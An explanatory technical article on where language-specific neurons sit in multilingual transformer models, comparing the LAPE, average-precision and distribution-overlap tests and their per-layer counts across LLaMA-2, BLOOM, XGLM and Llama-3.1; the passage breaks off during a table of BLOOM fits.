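# Why language-specific neurons cluster in the first and last layers of transformer language models

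## Tokens, layers and neurons

Multilingual language models contain neurons that respond mainly to text in one language. In several widely studied models, most of these neurons lie in the first few and last few layers. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) reported this layout in *Language-Specific Neurons* for LLaMA-2, which Meta trained mostly on English text. *NeuronMoE* (2026) builds on this work by using counts of such neurons to set how much capacity to add to each layer when extending a model to new languages. But *Language Arithmetics* (2025) found the neurons mainly in the later layers of newer models.

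A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The models discussed here are decoder-only transformers, which are stacks of layers that share the same structure but each have their own learned numbers. Each position in the text can draw on earlier positions but not later ones. To see what the layers and neurons do, it helps to follow one short sentence through the stack, first in English as "The flower is red" and then in Hindi as "फूल लाल है" (phūl lāl hai).

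### From text to tokens

Before text reaches the first layer, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens. Each token is an entry in a fixed list called the vocabulary, and may be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a fragment of a character. LLaMA-2's vocabulary has 32,000 entries. BLOOM, an openly released model whose training data cover 46 natural languages, has a vocabulary of 250,680 entries, according to *BLOOM+1* (2022).

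Most current tokenizers build their vocabulary with byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters or bytes. It counts which two neighbouring pieces occur together most often in a training corpus, merges that pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. How a word is split therefore depends on frequency in the corpus, as *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (2023) points out. If the corpus is mostly English, "flower" is common enough to get its own token, but the Hindi word फूल may well not be. Hindi has a further disadvantage when the procedure starts from bytes. The standard text encoding uses one byte for an unaccented Latin letter and three for each character of Devanagari, the script of Hindi, so the procedure needs two merges to form one Hindi letter.

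*The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) measured the effect for nine tokenizers on 2,009 sentences with parallel translations. GPT-4's tokenizer uses 4.78 times as many tokens for the Hindi sentences as for the English ones, and the tokenizer of Qwen2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, uses 4.43 times as many. Both use about one token per character for Devanagari text. At that rate the three Hindi words above would take eight to ten tokens, compared with four or so for the English sentence. Newer vocabularies have narrowed the gap considerably. The ratio for Hindi is 1.57 on GPT-4o's tokenizer, which has twice as many entries as GPT-4's, and 1.14 on the tokenizer of Sarvam-1, a model built for Indian languages.

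These extra tokens are usually called the token premium, and *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) notes that multilingual vocabularies over-represent some languages and under-represent others. Script accounts for much of the premium. Arimbur and colleagues found that GPT-4's tokenizer needed only 0.40 times as many tokens for Hindi strings that annotators had romanized (rewritten in Latin letters) as for the same strings in Devanagari. But languages written in Latin letters can also have a high premium. In *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, Roy, Roy and Patel (2026) found ratios of 5.2 for Hindi and 3.3 for Yoruba, which uses Latin letters with added tone marks and underdots, on Mistral-7B's tokenizer. The Yoruba figure is rough because the sample had only 120 items of beginner programming help and the Yoruba text was machine-translated.

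### The embedding and the residual stream

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, by looking it up in a table called the embedding. In the smallest LLaMA-2, each vector has 4,096 numbers. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) describes the table as holding one fixed vector per vocabulary entry, so the token for "flower" gets the same vector wherever it occurs. Some models, such as GPT-2, add a second vector that marks the token's position. BLOOM instead incorporates position through the attention scores (*BLOOM*, 2022).

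What enters the first layer of LLaMA-2 or BLOOM therefore depends on the tokens and on nothing else. The English and the Hindi sentence draw on different rows of the table. Any likeness between the vectors for "flower" and for the pieces of फूल is likeness that training has put into those rows. (Closer languages can share rows. The token "an" is common in English, French and German, and its vector is the same in all three.)

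From here on, each position in the text has one running vector, and every layer adds something to it. In symbols, if $h_i^{(j)}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $j$, then

$$h_i^{(j)} = h_i^{(j-1)} + u_i^{(j)},$$

where $u_i^{(j)}$ is the update that layer $j$ computes from the running vectors at this position and the ones before it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this running vector the residual stream. At any depth it is simply the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. One consequence will matter later: whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

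Each layer has two parts, an attention block and a feed-forward block. Attention copies information from the residual stream at one position into the stream at another, so the vector for "red" can include information about "flower". In LLaMA-2 and BLOOM the attention block runs first, so even the first layer's feed-forward neurons receive a vector that contains some context, though from only one round of attention.

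### What a neuron reads and writes

The feed-forward block processes each position separately. It consists of many parallel units called neurons. LLaMA-2 7B has about 352,000 neurons in 32 layers, or roughly 11,000 per layer.

Take a single neuron and let $x$ be the residual stream vector it receives, after a rescaling step. In BLOOM, which uses the plain form, the neuron has two learned vectors, $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$. It computes one number, its activation $a$, and adds a multiple of $w_{\text{out}}$ to the stream:

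$$a = \mathrm{GELU}(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x), \qquad \text{output} = a\, w_{\text{out}}.$$

The product $w_{\text{in}} \cdot x$ is large when $x$ points in roughly the same direction as $w_{\text{in}}$. GELU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. Researchers use the shorthand that the neuron reads the direction $w_{\text{in}}$ and writes the direction $w_{\text{out}}$.

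LLaMA and Mistral use a gated form, SwiGLU, which *Prox* (2026) describes as the most widely adopted gated variant in current models. Here the neuron has a third vector, $w_{\text{gate}}$, and its activation is a product:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x), \qquad \text{output} = a\, w_{\text{out}}.$$

SiLU, also called Swish, has nearly the same shape as GELU. A gated neuron reads two directions and writes one. Its activation can be strongly negative because the second factor can be negative. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, stress that the same neuron may therefore add its output vector to the stream or subtract it, depending on the context.

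Tang and colleagues count a neuron as active when its activation function outputs a value above zero, which for both curves happens exactly when the input is above zero. In BLOOM, this tests the neuron's whole activation. In LLaMA-2, it tests only the gate, and a neuron with an open gate may be adding $w_{\text{out}}$, subtracting it, or contributing almost nothing because $w_{\text{in}} \cdot x$ is near zero. So a count of how often a neuron is active on Hindi text measures something about what the neuron reads, but not what it writes.

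A neuron can write a quite different direction from the one it reads. In an example from Gerstner and Schütze, a neuron might read a direction that stands for Ireland and write one that stands for Dublin. They compared the vectors $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ across 12 models, including Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. In the early and middle layers, neurons tended to write a direction close to the one they read, which strengthens it in the residual stream. Neurons in later layers tended to write the opposite direction, which weakens the one they read.

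### The unembedding and the logit lens

After the last layer the model has to turn a vector back into a prediction about tokens. It rescales the final vector at each position and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix $U$ with one row per vocabulary entry:

$$z_i = U h_i^{(m)},$$

where $m$ is the number of layers. The result is a list of scores, called logits, one for each token. LLaMA-2 produces 32,000 of them, and a function called softmax converts them into probabilities that add up to one. If the text so far is "फूल लाल", the final vector has to give a high score to whichever token begins है, and that may be a whole word or a fragment of one letter. At the output end, then, the last layer must leave behind a vector from which $U$ can produce scores over tokens, just as at the input end the first layer receives vectors that tokens alone determine.

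The residual stream has the same length at every depth, so a researcher can apply the unembedding after any layer. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist tried this on GPT-2 in *interpreting GPT* (2020) and named the method the logit lens. It takes the vector after a middle layer, applies the final rescaling and the unembedding, and shows which tokens score highest. These are the tokens the model would favor if the remaining layers added nothing. They were not guaranteed to make sense, because a network could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same predictions, but yield gibberish through the lens. In GPT-2 the middle layers often gave sensible guesses, probably because each layer makes a small addition to the stream and has little reason to change the meaning of the stream's directions.

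Wendler and colleagues applied the lens to multilingual text. One of their prompts for Llama-2-7B listed French words with their Chinese translations and ended after "fleur", where the Chinese word for flower should follow. The last layer correctly ranked 花 first, but the lens decoded intermediate layers as the English word "flower".

The logit lens has known faults. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that in more than half of BLOOM's layers, the top token was often the input token rather than a prediction of the next one. In GPT-Neo, another open model, the lens systematically favoured some tokens over others compared with the final output, a bias that could distort comparisons between languages. Their alternative, the tuned lens, trains a small correction for each layer so that its readout matches the model's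 final prediction as closely as possible. Wendler and colleagues chose not to use it because a correction trained to reproduce the final Chinese answer would tend to erase the intermediate English they wanted to detect.

### Selective neurons and readable vectors

One way researchers look for language inside a model is to examine single neurons. A neuron is selective for Hindi if it is often active on Hindi text and seldom active on text in other languages. Neurons that pass a test of this kind are called *language-specific neurons*. One such test uses LAPE, a score that is low when a neuron fires mostly on one or two languages. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes a neuron in layer 31 associated with Arabic grammatical forms and prefixes. In a multilingual antonym task, this neuron's score perfectly separated the Arabic cases from the others. The paper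 found no neuron that controls the output language by itself.

The other way is to test whether a simple classifier can identify a text's language from the whole residual stream vector at a given layer. In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) did this for Llama 3.2 1B, a small model with 16 layers. They averaged the vectors over each sentence and trained a separate classifier for every layer on about 200 languages, with 5,000 sentences per language. The average F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, was 0.91 at the first layer and never fell below 0.88.

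They present this as contradicting the claim that language-specific information belongs to the first and last layers. The result is strong evidence, at least for this model, against the stronger version of that claim, which says that the middle layers discard information about which language the text is in. It doesn't establish where the selective neurons are. Suppose a layer has a thousand neurons, each active on 55% of Hindi tokens and 45% of English ones, independently of the rest. No sensible test would classify any of them as a Hindi neuron, since a guess based on one alone would be right only 55% of the time. A majority vote of all thousand would be right more than 99% of the time. Real neurons are not independent, but a classifier can still combine many small differences that a test on single neurons misses.

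The two measures can also disagree because information persists in the residual stream. A middle layer might have no neuron that responds specifically to Hindi, but Hindi would still be detectable in its vectors if the embedding or an early layer had added that information to the stream and nothing had since cancelled it.

If one neuron is active on Hindi and hardly ever otherwise, the direction it reads already separates Hindi from the rest, and a classifier could use that same direction. Selective neurons therefore imply that a classifier can identify the language at the point where they read, but the reverse does not follow. A classifier's success also does not show that the model uses the information. Belrose and colleagues repeat a standard warning that such classifiers can learn to rely on features with no bearing on the model's own performance, and argue that only an intervention on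 the network can test whether a feature matters to its output.

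## How language-specific neurons are identified

A layer profile counts the neurons in each layer that pass some test, so it depends on the test as well as on the model. Two tests from 2024 are widely used. Tang and colleagues score how unevenly a neuron fires across languages. Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, rank neurons by how well their average activation separates texts in one language from texts in the others. Zhao and colleagues, also in 2024, picked neurons by the effect of switching them off. Each test involves choices about cut-offs and units that have little to do with language but can change how many neurons are counted in each layer.

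### Scoring a neuron with LAPE

Tang and colleagues ran each model on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia articles in each of seven languages: English, Simplified Chinese, French, Spanish, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Japanese. They left out Japanese for BLOOM, which was not trained on it. For every neuron and every language $k$, they recorded the firing rate $p_k$, which is the share of tokens on which the neuron's activation function gives a positive output.

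The next step divides the rates by their sum, so that they add up to one, and takes the entropy of the result:

$$p'_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j}, \qquad \mathrm{LAPE} = -\sum_k p'_k \ln p'_k.$$

The score is 0 if the neuron fires on only one language and highest if it fires equally often on all languages. With seven languages, the maximum is $\ln 7$, or about 1.95.

Suppose a neuron fires on 60% of Chinese tokens and on 5% of tokens in each of the other six languages. The rates add up to 0.90, so after the division Chinese has 0.667 and each other language 0.056. The Chinese term contributes 0.27 to the entropy and the other six contribute 0.16 each, which gives 1.23. Here is the same calculation for some other invented neurons:

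| Firing rates | LAPE | Any rate above 0.515? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 on Chinese, 0.05 on each other language | 1.23 | yes |
| 0.30 on Chinese, 0.025 on each other language | 1.23 | no |
| 0.60 on Chinese and Japanese, 0.05 on the other five | 1.31 | yes |
| 0.60 on Chinese, 0.30 on each other language | 1.91 | yes |
| 0.01 on Chinese, 0 on every other language | 0 | no |

Halving all of a neuron's firing rates doesn't change its score, because the division removes any common factor. Selecting by score alone would therefore include neurons that hardly ever fire. To exclude them, the method also requires a neuron's firing rate to exceed a threshold on at least one language. Tang and colleagues set this threshold at the 95th percentile of all firing rates in the model, which is 0.515 for LLaMA-2 70B. The first and second neurons in the table have identical scores, but only the first passes the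 threshold.

The method then keeps the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores. The paper describes this step before the threshold, but judging by its results, the threshold is applied first. It reports about 23,000 selected neurons in LLaMA-2 70B, which is a full 1% of the model's 2.29 million, and removing any neurons afterward would have left fewer than 1%. *Language Arithmetics* states that it removes weakly active neurons first and then takes the lowest-scoring 1% to 5%.

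A selected neuron counts as specific to every language on which its activation rate exceeds the threshold. As *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out, a neuron that several languages share can therefore still count as language-specific. In LLaMA-2 70B, the lists for the seven languages have about 34,500 entries in total, about 50% more than the number of selected neurons, so adding up the separate languages' profiles counts many neurons more than once.

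### What the cut-offs do to the layers

The last neuron in the table fires on one Chinese token in a hundred and on nothing else. It might detect a single common character. Its entropy is the lowest possible, but the threshold excludes it. If such detectors are mostly in the first layers, where a neuron's input depends mostly on the token itself, then LAPE undercounts language-specific neurons there.

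The threshold is also the same in every layer, although firing rates differ a lot between layers. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026), which proposes an alternative test, gives the average rates for Llama-3.1-8B, a newer Meta model with 32 layers. The average gate is positive on 38% of tokens in the first layer, 16% to 23% in layers 5 to 24, and 48% in the last layer. A threshold of about 0.5 would be roughly three times the average rate in layer 18 but barely above the average in layer 32. Other things being equal, this makes it harder for neurons in the middle layers to qualify.

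But a high firing rate can also make a neuron less likely to be selected. The fourth neuron in the table fires twice as often on Chinese as on any other language, but its entropy of 1.91 is still close to the maximum because it fires so much on the others. In a layer with high firing rates, many neurons clear the threshold but few have low entropy. The counts for Llama-3.1-8B do not follow the firing rates either. Gates in the first three layers are positive on 34% to 38% of tokens, and LAPE identifies 56 neurons there. In layers 28 and 29, gates are positive on 29% to 31% of tokens, and LAPE identifies 1,295. The threshold may lower the counts in the middle layers somewhat, but it can't account for the whole pattern across layers.

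The 1% cut makes each layer's count depend on the neurons in other layers. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 feed-forward neurons, and LAPE selects 4,587 of them regardless of how selective they are. If further training made neurons in the last layers more selective, the count in the middle layers would fall even if the middle neurons didn't change. LAPE would still select 1% of the neurons in a model with almost no selectivity for language. LAPE profiles can therefore show where in a model the most selective neurons are, but comparing the totals of two models can't show which has more language-specific neurons.

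Scores also depend on which languages are compared, as *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) notes. A neuron that responds to Chinese characters looks specific to Chinese if Japanese is excluded but shared if it is included. The paper tries a measure without this dependence, which counts a neuron as relevant when its activation exceeds a chosen percentile of all activations, rather than zero, and keeps the top-ranked neurons. The new cut-off may be biased too, since a percentile taken over the whole model favours layers with generally large activations.

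Two studies applied LAPE to Llama-3.1-8B with different sets of languages. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* used the original seven languages and Wikipedia text, and *Language Arithmetics* used 21 languages and a web corpus. In both, the number of language-specific neurons peaks in layers 28 and 29, with a much smaller peak around layer 4. At least for this model, the choice of languages hardly affects how the neurons are distributed across layers, and it is unlikely to explain why newer models have their language-specific neurons mainly in the later layers.

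### The average precision test

Kojima and colleagues adapted their test from Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff's *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models* (2021), which searches GPT-2 for units that respond to a concept such as "bird". They use 500 short texts in each of six languages: English, German, French, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. For each text, they average a neuron's output over all the tokens and treat the average as a prediction of whether the text is in a given language, such as French.

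Average precision (AP) is calculated from a ranking of the 3,000 texts from the highest average activation to the lowest. Each French text is assigned the fraction of texts up to and including it that are French, and AP is the mean of these 500 fractions. It is 1 if all the French texts come first, about 0.17 if the order is random, and about 0.09 if all the French texts come last.

For each language, Kojima and colleagues kept the 1,000 neurons with the highest AP and the 1,000 with the lowest. For French, the second group has reliably lower activations on French than on other languages, so a low activation in this group indicates French just as well as a high activation in the first. LAPE misses neurons like these. For example, a neuron that never fires on French but fires equally often on the other six languages has a LAPE score of $\ln 6$, or 1.79, which is close to the maximum.

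Suau and colleagues used a neuron's highest output in a text, whereas the adapted test uses its mean output. The mean favours neurons that respond throughout a text over those that respond to one word, but unlike LAPE's threshold, it does not rule out word detectors. For example, a neuron might respond strongly to a word found in nearly every French sentence and otherwise give an almost constant output. If the word makes up 5% of French tokens, the neuron's firing rate of 0.05 is far below LAPE's threshold. Its mean output would still be higher on nearly all French texts than on other texts, so its AP would be close to 1. The AP test could therefore find more neurons than LAPE in layers with many word detectors.

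The tests also give different results for shared neurons. If a neuron is equally active on Chinese and Japanese, the top of its ranking is an even mix of the two, so its AP for Chinese is only about 0.5 and it will probably not make the top 1,000. LAPE selects such a neuron, as the third row of the table shows. This difference probably helps explain why Kojima and colleagues found an overlap of less than 5% between the lists for any two languages, while Tang and colleagues found that Chinese and Japanese shared about 25% of their neurons in LLaMA-2 70B.

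Like LAPE, the AP test keeps only the neurons with the most extreme scores. If enough neurons elsewhere reach an AP of 0.95, a middle layer could have thousands of neurons at 0.9 and contribute nothing to the profile. The test is also much stricter in large models, because it keeps 2,000 neurons per language regardless of model size. That is 0.9% of all neurons in XGLM-564M, one of the smallest models tested, and 0.09% in LLaMA-2 13B.

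### Which units count as neurons

Kojima and colleagues give LLaMA-2 7B 1,359,872 neurons, almost four times the 352,000 that Tang and colleagues count in the same model. The difference is in the definition. Suau and colleagues had counted every output of every weight matrix in a transformer layer, including those in the attention block. For a residual stream of length $D$ in GPT-2, this gives $3D$ outputs for attention's queries, keys and values, $D$ for the attention block's output, $4D$ for the feed-forward neurons and $D$ for the feed-forward block's output, or $9D$ in all. The AP study's total for BLOOM-560M fits this formula exactly, since 24 layers times 9 times 1,024 is 221,184. The total for LLaMA-2 7B fits as well, once the count includes the extra matrix of its gated neurons:

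$$32 \times (4 \times 4096 + 2 \times 11008 + 4096) = 1{,}359{,}872.$$

In this sum the first term in brackets is the attention block. The second is the feed-forward neurons, each of which contributes two units, $w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x$ and $w_{\text{in}} \cdot x$. The last is the feed-forward block's output. The same calculation gives the right total for LLaMA-2 13B. About 39% of the units in the 7B model are therefore in attention, 52% are halves of feed-forward neurons, and 10% are single coordinates of the vector that the feed-forward block adds to the residual stream. (The study leaves out the embedding and the unembedding, on the grounds that they are obviously tied to particular languages.)

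An output coordinate is a sum over all 11,008 neurons in its layer, so it could separate French from other languages even in a layer where no single neuron does, just as a classifier can by combining many weak differences. The broader definition could therefore identify language-specific units in middle layers that have no language-specific neurons. Kojima and colleagues still found most of their units in the first and last few layers, which is some evidence that the scarcity in the middle is not a result of looking only at feed-forward neurons. However, their histograms pool all types of unit, so they cannot show whether the feed-forward neurons alone would have the same profile.

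In gated models, LAPE uses the sign of the gate, but it could instead use the sign of the whole activation, which is the product of the gate and the second factor. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* tried LAPE on this product in Llama-3.1-8B, and it worked poorly. The product is positive on almost exactly half of all tokens in every layer, and the rate is about the same for every language, so nearly every neuron has a score close to the maximum. The paper measured selection quality by disrupting the chosen neurons and dividing the damage to the target language by the damage to other languages. This ratio was 22.8 with the gate and 4.5 with the product. In practice, LAPE profiles of gated models therefore count only neurons with language-selective gates.

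### Comparing whole distributions

The test that this study proposes uses the full range of activations instead of their sign. For each neuron and each of the same seven languages, it builds a histogram of the gate's activation over 100,000 Wikipedia tokens. It then computes how much each pair of histograms overlaps:

$$S[k,k'] = \int \min\big(p_k(v),\, p_{k'}(v)\big)\, dv,$$

where $p_k(v)$ is now the density of activation value $v$ on language $k$. The overlap is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they have no values in common. The method divides the languages into two groups so that the largest overlap between a language in one group and a language in the other is as small as possible. If that overlap is below a cut-off, the neuron qualifies, and the smaller group becomes its language or languages. In Llama-3.1-8B the cut-off is 0.40, and it admits 2,972 neurons for a single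 language and 654 for two or three.

The new method also finds neurons that methods based on firing rate miss. A neuron's gate value may be positive in all seven languages but much larger in one, or negative in all seven but at a distinct level in one. The effect is greatest for English, to which LAPE assigns 61 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B and the new method assigns 188. On English text, 70% of these 188 have a negative average activation, compared with at most 4% for any other language. Many English neurons therefore become inactive when the text is English, much like the low-AP neurons that Kojima and colleagues included.

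To compare the methods, the study replaced each selected neuron's activation with its average on the other languages and measured how much worse the model predicted text in the target language. The damage per neuron was 4.9 times as great as with LAPE on Wikipedia text and 5.4 times as great on FLORES, a set of translated sentences. Shifting random neurons in the same layers by an equivalent distance did about 1% as much damage as disrupting the selected ones.

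Part of the advantage comes from the type of intervention. The appendix also gives results for setting the activations to zero, which is how Tang and colleagues disabled neurons. Repeating the per-neuron calculation with those Wikipedia figures gives a ratio of about 2.4 instead of 4.9, and the total damage is slightly lower than LAPE's. Much of the difference comes from English, whose neurons already have activations near zero on English text, so setting them to zero changes little.

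The next table compares the two profiles using the study's counts for each layer, grouped into rough thirds. It covers Llama-3.1-8B and SmolLM3-3B, a small open model with 36 layers. The overlap rows include only neurons specific to a single language.

| Model and test | Early third | Middle third | Late third | Last four layers alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, LAPE | 7% | 16% | 77% | 35% |
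| Llama-3.1-8B, overlap | 6% | 8% | 87% | 55% |
| SmolLM3-3B, LAPE | 14% | 10% | 75% | 35% |
| SmolLM3-3B, overlap | 13% | 6% | 81% | 48% |

The overlap test has no firing-rate threshold, yet the middle layers' share of the selected neurons is smaller than under LAPE, by half in Llama-3.1-8B. This suggests that LAPE's threshold is not the main reason for the low counts in the middle. In Llama-3.1-8B, the early peak is very small under either test, although the study calls the profiles U-shaped. Counts in the early layers also seem to depend more on the method than counts in the late layers. In SmolLM3-3B, LAPE finds 44 neurons in the first layer and the overlap test finds 131, even though the overlap test selects far fewer neurons in total.

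Neurons shared by two or three languages are rare in the first layers and more common in later ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, 21 of these 654 neurons are in the first four layers and 358 are in the last four. A test that tends to reject shared neurons, such as the AP test, therefore removes more neurons from the late layers than from the early ones.

The overlap test could still miss some neurons in the middle layers, because it uses the gate's value after the activation function. As its input becomes more negative, SiLU dips below zero and then rises back towards it, so inputs of −0.5 and −2.5 both give an output of about −0.19. A neuron's gate values can therefore differ clearly between two languages before the function but look alike after it. This is more likely in the middle layers than in the first or last layers, because gates there are negative on about four tokens in five.

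## How many there are in each layer, model by model

### Czech and English in XGLM

Bhattacharya and Bojar (2023) made the earliest of these counts in *Unveiling Multilinguality in Transformer Models*. They compared Czech and English in one model, XGLM 1.7B, which has 24 layers and was trained on 30 languages. They fed the model sentences with the same meaning in both languages, in growing fragments ("Europol", then "Europol shall", then "Europol shall process"), and listed the ten most active neurons in every layer for each fragment. They counted a neuron as Czech-specific if it was listed for at least one Czech fragment and no English fragment, and as English-specific in the opposite case.

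In XGLM, the number of Czech-specific neurons dropped in layers 8 to 15, but the number of English-specific neurons did not. XGLM's training data had about 93 times as many English tokens as Czech ones, so the first evidence that language-specific neurons cluster in the first and last layers came from the language with much less training data.

A second measurement used each neuron's activations to guess whether a fragment was Czech or English. Neurons whose activations predicted the language with moderate accuracy were most common near the input, and their number rose again in the last few layers.

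Both results are rough. A single appearance in an English top ten disqualifies a Czech neuron, so the counts depend on how many sentences the sample contains. With only two languages, the comparison can't distinguish a neuron that responds to Czech from one that responds to anything other than English.

### Three sizes of LLaMA-2

Tang and colleagues base the claim in their main text on LLaMA-2 70B, which has 80 layers. They describe the distribution across its layers as a skewed U, with about 7,000 language-specific neurons in layer 2, around 100 in each of layers 5 to 47, and more than 1,000 in each of the last four. Their appendix gives counts by layer and language for this model, the two smaller LLaMA-2 models and BLOOM 7B. The next table adds up those counts over all languages, so a neuron specific to two languages is counted twice.

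| Model | Layers | First two layers | Rest of the first half | Second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 32 | 1,304 (26%) | 435 (9%) | 3,285 (65%) |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 40 | 2,263 (27%) | 1,139 (14%) | 4,836 (59%) |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 80 | 7,679 (22%) | about 3,950 (11%) | about 22,900 (66%) |
| BLOOM 7B | 30 | 0 | 27 (0.4%) | 6,043 (99.6%) |

The early cluster in LLaMA-2 is large compared with an even spread, which would put 6% of the language-specific neurons in the first two layers of the 7B model and 2.5% in those of the 70B model. The cluster is also very narrow, as layer 3 has a total of only 7 of these neurons in the 7B model, 9 in the 13B model and 26 in the 70B model. The peak shifts slightly with model size, from layer 1 in the 7B model to layer 2 in the 70B model. The 13B model has more than 1,000 in each of those two layers.

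The figure of 7,000 for layer 2 of the 70B model also seems to include shared neurons more than once, since the seven languages' counts for that layer add up to 6,884. The number of distinct neurons could be much smaller, but it is at least 1,589, the count for Vietnamese alone.

French in LLaMA-2 7B is a typical case. The per-layer counts add up to 259 neurons in layers 1 and 2, 120 in layers 3 to 20, and 643 in layers 21 to 32, for a total of 1,022. The late group is about two and a half times as large as the early one but is spread over twelve layers. Layer 1 has 220 French neurons, while layer 27, the fullest of the late layers, has 86. Chinese and Japanese have a larger share of their neurons in the middle of the same model, with 28% and 31% in layers 3 to 20, compared with 12% for French.

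Languages also differ in where their late neurons are. The table below gives sums for three groups of layers in LLaMA-2 70B.

| Language | Layers 1–2 | Layers 54–64 | Layers 79–80 | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1,101 | 1,656 | 475 | 6,082 |
| Spanish | 1,198 | 1,738 | 483 | 6,154 |
| Indonesian | 944 | 1,660 | 418 | 6,106 |
| Vietnamese | 1,617 | 791 | 371 | 4,980 |
| Chinese | 1,085 | 533 | 934 | 5,153 |
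| Japanese | 1,379 | 494 | 840 | 5,216 |
| English | 355 | 17 | 170 | 836 |

Neuron counts for French, Spanish and Indonesian have an extra rise well before the last layer. French climbs to 190 neurons in layer 60, falls to 60 in layer 71 and climbs again to 256 in layer 79. More than a quarter of the neurons for each of these three languages are in layers 54 to 64, which make up 14% of the model's layers. Chinese and Japanese have almost no such rise. Excluding layer 2, their counts peak in the last two layers, possibly because of how the vocabulary handles their characters. The smaller LLaMA-2 models show the same difference. In the 7B model, excluding layer 1, the layer with the most neurons is the last one for Chinese and Japanese, but layer 27 for French.

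The U shape is a sum of the profiles of individual languages, which are not all U-shaped. In the 70B model, for example, a plot for French has three peaks, and the middle one is about three quarters of the way through the layers.

Tang and colleagues also applied LAPE to Mistral, OPT and Phi-2, but for these models they report only the effect of switching off the selected neurons. The results indicate that LAPE finds neurons that matter for a given language in those models too. They don't include which layers the neurons are in, so they are not evidence that the neurons cluster in the first and last layers.

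### BLOOM 7B has no early cluster

The last row of the first table contradicts the general claim made in the same paper. LAPE selected no neurons in layers 1 to 4 of BLOOM 7B for any of the six languages. The last five layers contain 587 of the 680 neurons for French and 89% of the neurons for all languages together. The combined count rises steadily from 382 in layer 26 to 1,837 in layer 30.

Indonesian accounts for 2,823 of the 6,070 entries in BLOOM's table, although it makes up only 1.39% of the training data. A profile summed over languages therefore largely reflects Indonesian. This doesn't explain the missing early cluster, because every other language lacks one too.

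LAPE only ranks neurons against others in the same model, so some neurons in BLOOM's early layers may be selective, but less so than those in its late layers. Still, the two families differ at least under this test, because the same rule selected more than 1,000 neurons in the first two layers of every size of LLaMA-2.

### What the AP test finds in the same families

Kojima and colleagues concluded from the AP test that language-specific neurons are mainly in the first and last few layers, whatever the language, model size or model family. They tested three sizes each of XGLM and BLOOM, the largest with about 3 billion parameters, and two sizes of LLaMA-2. (Their units include attention outputs as well as feed-forward neurons.) Their profiles are histograms, but an appendix summarizes each one by fitting a beta distribution, a curve with two parameters:

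$$f(x) \propto x^{\alpha-1}(1-x)^{\beta-1}.$$

Here $x$ is depth, from 0 at the first layer to 1 at the last. If $\alpha$ is below 1, the curve rises towards the first layer, and if $\alpha$ is above 1, the curve falls to zero there. $\beta$ does the same for the last layer. The curve is U-shaped only if both are below 1.

The 96 fits for language-specific units cover six languages in eight models, with separate curves for the 1,000 units with the highest AP and the 1,000 with the lowest. In all 96, $\beta$ is below 1, so every curve rises towards the end of the model. In 13 of them, $\alpha$ is above 1, so those curves have no early peak. For units from the middle of the AP ranking, which are the least informative about a language, both parameters are above 1 in 47 of 48 fits, so these units are most common in the middle layers.

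XGLM fits the general claim best. For its highest-AP units, $\alpha$ is between 0.38 and 0.72 in every language and size. The 13 exceptions are all for German in BLOOM or for German, French and Spanish in LLaMA-2. Japanese has an early rise in all three BLOOM models even though, like German, it is not among BLOOM's listed training languages, so absence from that list does not by itself explain the German exceptions.

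The LLaMA-2 exceptions are more of a problem, because Tang and colleagues tested the same models. In LLaMA-2 7B, $\alpha$ is 1.37 for the highest-AP French units and 1.76 for the Spanish ones, but LAPE puts about a quarter of each language's neurons in the first two layers. Summarizing the profile with a beta distribution probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because a beta distribution with the same mean and variance as Tang and colleagues' French counts has an $\alpha$ of about 0.55. The two tests agree for Chinese, with an $\alpha$ of 0.48 and 24% of LAPE's Chinese neurons in the first two layers.

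One possible reason is that many of the early neurons respond to both French and Spanish, since the AP test, unlike LAPE, tends to reject shared neurons. This is a guess, because neither paper breaks down shared neurons by layer. If it is right, part of LLaMA-2's early cluster is specific to a group of languages rather than to a single one.

In BLOOM the disagreement runs the other way, with the AP test finding an early rise in the smaller models where LAPE finds nothing in the 7B model. The paper's fits for the highest-AP units suggest that size may have something to do with it:

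| Language | $\alpha$ in BLOOM 560M | $\alpha$ in BLOOM 1.7B | $\alpha$ in BLOOM 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| French | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Spanish | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Chinese | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

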